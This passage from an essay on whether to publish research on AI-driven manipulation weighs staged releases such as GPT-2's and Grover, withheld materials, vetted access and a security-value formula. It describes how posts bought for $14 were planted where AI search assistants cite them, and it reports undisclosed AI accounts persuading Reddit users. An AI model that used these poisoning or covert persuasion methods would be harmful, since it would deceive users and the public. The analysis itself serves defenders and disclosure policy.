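Takedown reports cover only the operations that investigators caught and companies chose to describe. OpenAI published 30 cases in two and a half years, about one a month, but nobody can infer from this how many operations used ChatGPT, let alone other models. Operators who write their work reports in ChatGPT are easier to catch than careful ones, so the published cases probably make operators look clumsier than they are.

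The same gap makes it hard to tell whether exposure deters anyone. One reason investigators know that Stop News continued is that its operators came back to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have seen no further activity whether they had given up or moved to an open-weight model on their own computers. Some operators may well make that move, as OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean that fewer people were running operations or that more of them had learned to avoid American companies.

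Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have an incentive to pick the ones that best show customers and governments that they are vigilant. Researchers and journalists who specialise in disinformation have a similar incentive to find threats. Rid says some reporters told him that their editors expected a steady supply of big disinformation stories.

OpenAI's June 2026 report involves a more direct conflict of interest. In the Data Center Bandwagon campaign, operators in China posed as Americans and posted complaints that data centres were raising household electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI needs data centres for its business, and its report describes AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. The second operation in the report, Tech and Tariffs, targeted OpenAI itself. The operation's network appeared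 to include X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

OpenAI acknowledged that people had real concerns about energy prices, called the wider debate legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion. But even an accurate report could distort the debate more than the fake accounts did if a politician or a developer used it to dismiss residents who object to a data centre as victims of Chinese propaganda.

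By Rid's test, it is hard to justify publicising this campaign widely, because almost nobody had noticed it. OpenAI argues that the campaign matters because it shows which messages Chinese operators are testing. That is useful to platforms and researchers, but they could have learned it from a technical report with little publicity. They would also have to take much of it on trust, because outsiders can examine the posts on X, but only OpenAI can see the ChatGPT records that connect those posts to operators in China.

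## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

A team with a finding about manipulation can decide separately which parts to release, to whom, and when. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the security value of the options. The table makes this comparison for the parts of a paper on the invented worries trick.

| Part | What it saves an attacker | Defenders who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | Little, beyond doubt about whether the trick works | Anyone deciding whether to act |
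| General mechanism | Having the idea | People who write warnings |
| Exact prompts | Writing and testing instructions | Teams that test defences against a strong attack |
| Code | Engineering work | Researchers who repeat the study |
| Data, including transcripts | Collecting examples to train on | Researchers who check the analysis or study who resists |
| Model weights | The cost of training | Teams that build detectors |

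A team can release each part of its research to everyone, to researchers it has vetted, or only to the platforms and AI companies that could act on it. It can do so immediately, after a delay or once a defence is ready. Starting with few readers is safer, because the team can widen access later but can't take back what it has made public. However, holding back a part may only delay its appearance. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without practical tools often leads others to build them.

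### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI chose a staged release, which means publishing a model or result in parts over time so that its makers can watch the effects before releasing more. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe the stages:

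- February: the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, or weights.
- May: a version with 355 million parameters, and sample texts from all four versions to help people build detectors.
- August: a version with 774 million parameters.
- November: the full version, with 1.5 billion.

OpenAI used the nine months to have outsiders study the unreleased versions. Four research organisations received the model under a legal agreement, used it through a secure interface, or did both. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts. The score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their own ideology.

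OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues report that some people discussed misusing GPT-2, but the discussions had declined by mid-May and those involved showed little technical understanding. The team thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the interest, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted would-be attackers. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. The monitoring revealed much more about amateurs than about state agencies, which don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

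By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had also replicated it, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to release a full-size version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released a full-size copy of GPT-2 (*OpenGPT-2*) after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. The students had never worked on language models before, and the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They adapted code that the makers of Grover, a fake news generator, had already published, which made it easier to copy the model OpenAI was still withholding.

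OpenAI's caution seems to have had some effect, although some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made it pointless. As of August, nobody had publicly released a full-size copy, so for at least six months anyone who wanted one had to train it. A small spam business probably could not have done that, though well-funded attackers could have. Secrecy was never going to last much longer, because OpenAI had already published a description of the method and a small working model.

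Withholding also had an effect after the delay ended. OpenAI did not release its training data, so the Brown students built a substitute dataset. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading that dataset close to 500,000 times a month.

### Grover and the argument for releasing the weapon

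A University of Washington team had similar worries but drew the opposite conclusion. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that could write a whole news article from a headline. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. Trained on 5,000 examples, it distinguished these articles from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector. The team concluded that keeping such generators private would leave defenders with little recourse.

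Taken alone, this argument is circular. A detector for Grover's articles protects people only if attackers have Grover or something similar, and releasing Grover is one way for them to get it. The team answered that attackers could easily build their own. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, team member Rowan Zellers put the cost of the largest version at $35,000 and argued that a serious adversary would train something bigger. The case for release therefore depends on how likely an attacker was to have a similar model without it, and that likelihood was high for a state and lower for a lone operator.

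The team could also have compromised by releasing only the medium-sized Grover as a generator and offering the largest version as a detection service. This would have given defenders a clear lead over anyone using the released model, because the largest version was 98.7% accurate against the medium one's articles. A detector built from the medium version was 79.5% accurate against articles from the largest, where guessing would give 50%.

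However, attackers could use a public detection service to filter their output, and the articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards. Zellers and colleagues found that a related method, generating many texts and keeping a selection, did not work well for very long texts. Filtering may therefore help attackers more with short comments than with full articles.

OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-2. It released a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, and acknowledged that the release would help adversaries evade detection. It also thought 95% was too low for the detector to be used alone. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

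### What papers hold back in 2026

Researchers now often publish their measurements but withhold anything that would work as a finished tool. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied whether ordinary web posts can appear in the answers of AI assistants that search the web. They invented a concept, published articles about it on sites that assistants often cite, and found that eight of ten assistants cited the articles within a week. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts within half an hour, and within another hour Doubao, a Chinese assistant, had cited one.

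The team withheld its templates for writing such posts and gave three reasons for publishing the rest. First, firms already sell this service. Second, defenders need the measurements to set priorities, whereas manipulators can buy or observe the know-how. Third, without the measurements, nobody outside the trade could judge how serious the problem is.

The $14 purchase is good evidence that attackers have another route, although it was a single case. But withholding the templates may be less useful than withholding details of where to post, since any chatbot can write an article. Knowing where to post it is harder, and the paper provides much of that information. It names sites that assistants favour and reports that a single article on one of them appeared in answers sooner than a matching article on a rarely cited site. In the best case, the rarely cited site needed 20 posts to get any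 notice, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got none within a week.

In this case, specific companies can act on the finding. Liu and colleagues reported their results to all ten companies, and six replied that they would take them into account. Those replies do not mean that the problem has been fixed, and the team had not tested the defences it proposed, such as limiting how much an answer relies on any one site.

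*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that could easily be used for attack. The system writes replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen AI agents, each imitating a real pro-Russian account on X, score and criticise each reply, and another agent then revises the instructions that produced it. Two human judges chose replies written with the revised instructions over earlier versions more than 80% of the time.

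Kronfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the same process could improve harmful messages. They released their code, data and original prompts but withheld the revised prompts, the full list of rhetorical techniques and their definitions, and the material used to imitate real accounts. They argue that the system adds convenience more than new ability, because it is a cheap substitute for testing messages on an audience.

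Withholding the list probably achieves little, because the list follows published research that the paper cites, and the paper prints the most effective combinations, such as repetition in an emotional style. The revised prompts are harder to reconstruct, but they answer particular pro-Russian claims, and an attacker would want prompts for different messages. The released code probably provides much of the convenience that worried the team. Withholding the imitated accounts makes more sense, because it also protects the people behind them.

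Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) faced a similar decision in their research on manipulating AI models instead of people. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, they tested how far a sentence added to a prompt, such as an emotional appeal, changes a model's moral choices. To limit misuse, they emphasised overall patterns over recipes for steering each model. But they also released their testing software and data, which a reader could use to work out what sways a particular model.

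In all three cases, the protection depends on how hard it would be to rebuild the missing part from what is public. A team can test this before publication by asking a colleague who did not work on the project to rebuild it from the draft and seeing how long it takes.

### The Zurich experiment nobody published

The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment is a rare case of researchers withholding a whole study. Over several months, the team used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum without telling its members. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected strongly, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

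By then a draft summary had circulated with the main finding that the AI accounts were much better than people at changing minds. News reports described the method, including the invented identities and the use of people's posting histories to guess their age, sex and politics. An attacker could learn from this that the approach worked and roughly how to copy it.

The unpublished material was mostly useful for checking the claims. Without it, outsiders cannot properly examine whether the human comparison was fair or whether the invented identities made any difference, and platforms cannot search the full data for patterns that would reveal similar accounts. As a security measure, the suppression probably protected almost nobody, and it may have left defenders slightly worse off.

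The study was withheld mainly for ethical rather than security reasons. The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, and publication would have rewarded them for it. Refusing to publish may discourage others from running similar experiments, and it keeps participants' data out of circulation. These are good reasons, but they don't show that withholding a persuasion study makes manipulation harder. Letting a few independent researchers check the data in private would have been one way to respect both concerns.

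### What withholding costs

If a team withholds its materials, other researchers may be unable to repeat the work. The Brown students asked GPT-2's creators several times for details of the model and its evaluation, without success. They could not tell whether they had filtered their training data the way GPT-2's creators had, so any difference in results might have come from the data or from a mistake. Persuasion studies have the same problem, because a small change in a prompt can change the effect.

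Errors also last longer when fewer people can look for them. VIGINUM and independent researchers could correct OpenAI's rating of Stop News because OpenAI had published it. If a company keeps an exaggerated persuasion result private, it could spend money on the wrong defence without anyone outside knowing.

Withholding research also leaves companies as the main experts on their own products. A company that finds its chatbot manipulative has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and it can justify its silence by saying that publication would help attackers, a claim outsiders cannot check. Even a sincere company can share the wrong things. Zellers complained in The Gradient that OpenAI gave journalists a demonstration of the most capable GPT-2, while researchers who wanted to defend against it at first got only a weaker version.

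### Vetted access and how it fails

Vetted access is meant to avoid these drawbacks by giving sensitive parts only to people with a good reason to have them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, but each agreement took extensive negotiation, and the company ended up with four partners. The Grover team used an application form and shared its largest model with more than 30 research teams. Zellers still called the arrangement "far from ideal", because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up its own rules. Another group with a more dangerous model might choose different rules. In September 2019 the team dropped the form and let anyone download the model.

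A recipient may also leak the material, or someone may steal it. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked 12 days later. If a team sends out files, it can't restrict access to them again after a leak.

Letting vetted researchers use a model on the team's own servers reduces that risk, since the team can see what they do and cut off their access. Zellers objected that this would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of research. He was probably right about building a detector like Grover, because the researchers had to train the model. But someone who only wants to test whether a warning protects people from a persuasive chatbot doesn't need the weights.

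The choice of who gets access can also distort the findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that auditors may fear losing early access to a model if they share unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access. Such a board would also help with companies guarding knowledge of their own products, but it would have to admit people from outside the usual universities. Journalists and small platforms, the defenders who most often lack the knowledge, are unlikely to pass a test designed for research laboratories.

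### One paper, four ways to release it

The formula for security value lets us compare these options for the paper on the worries trick. All the numbers are invented and start from the earlier persuasion example, in which publication prevents 0.027 of the expected harm H. The harm that publication adds is (1 − qA) · aA · u, which is the chance that attackers would otherwise lack the knowledge, times the chance that they can apply it, times their uplift.

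| What the team releases | Harm prevented | Harm added | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results alone | 0.027 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 | +0.009H |
| Results and exact prompts | 0.027 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.030 | −0.003H |
| Results and weights tuned to persuade | 0.027 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084 | −0.057H |
| Private notice to platforms and AI companies | 0.020 | Almost none | About +0.020H |

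Releasing the prompts makes the trick easier to apply, which is enough to turn a small benefit into a small harm. Releasing the weights does more damage because it lets more attackers use the trick and makes each of them more effective. Releasing the weights would have to prevent more than three times as much harm as releasing the results alone to break even.

Private notice prevents less harm than publication because journalists, small platforms and the public never hear of the trick, but its net result is better because attackers don't hear of it either. If the team notifies the companies and later publishes the results, the total returns to +0.009H. On these numbers, publishing after private notice adds 0.011H of harm, but it lets outsiders check the work and warn the public.

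That ranking depends heavily on u. The persuasion experiments suggest that u could be about 0.03 for better instructions. Publishing only the results would then add just 0.003H of harm and have a security value of +0.024H, slightly better than private notice. The two options are equal when u is about 0.08. Private notice also does worse if the companies ignore it. If it prevents less than 0.009H of harm, publishing only the results is better even when u is 0.2.

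The case for withholding the weights is much less sensitive to such guesses, because u would have to fall from 0.4 to below 0.13 before releasing the weights did more good than harm. A sensible plan for this paper would be to notify the companies first, give them a few months, and then publish the effect sizes and the general mechanism. The researchers could share the prompts on request with teams that test defences, but would not release the weights. During the delay, they could also prepare a public warning to publish with the paper, which would prevent more harm without giving attackers anything more.

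### When the choice turns out to be wrong

The clearest sign that a team has released too much is an operation that copies details found only in its paper. The team can make copying easier to spot by putting a harmless but distinctive phrase in whatever it releases. Liu and colleagues similarly put invented terms in their posts and searched for them in the assistants' answers. Many attackers are careless enough to leave such a phrase in, though a careful one would remove it.

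Another sign is that someone has turned the research into a tool that takes no skill to use. Within months of GPT-2's first release, people had built Reddit and Discord bots around it. Solaiman and colleagues considered easy interfaces a substantial threat because they enable misuse by people who could not have used the model on their own.

A team may have withheld too much if several groups replicate the work within weeks, because the secrecy is then mostly hindering honest readers. Other signs are that defenders ask for material they need and cannot get, or that companies do nothing after receiving a private notice.

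Releasing too much is harder to correct than withholding too much, which the team can fix by publishing the rest. Once people have copied a prompt or downloaded a model, removing the original stops only newcomers who don't find a copy. Chatbots can also keep citing ordinary web posts after they are deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted their test articles after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing some of them four days later. They did not control the 13 posts from the marketing firm and could only ask for their removal.

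A team can still limit the damage. It can cancel the remaining stages of a release, as OpenAI said it might do if people misused the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, or shut down a model that runs on its own servers. It can also tell platforms and AI companies exactly what it released and give them the withheld prompts and transcripts, so they can look for copies and test their defences. Attackers already have the method by then, so sharing more with defenders carries less risk than before.
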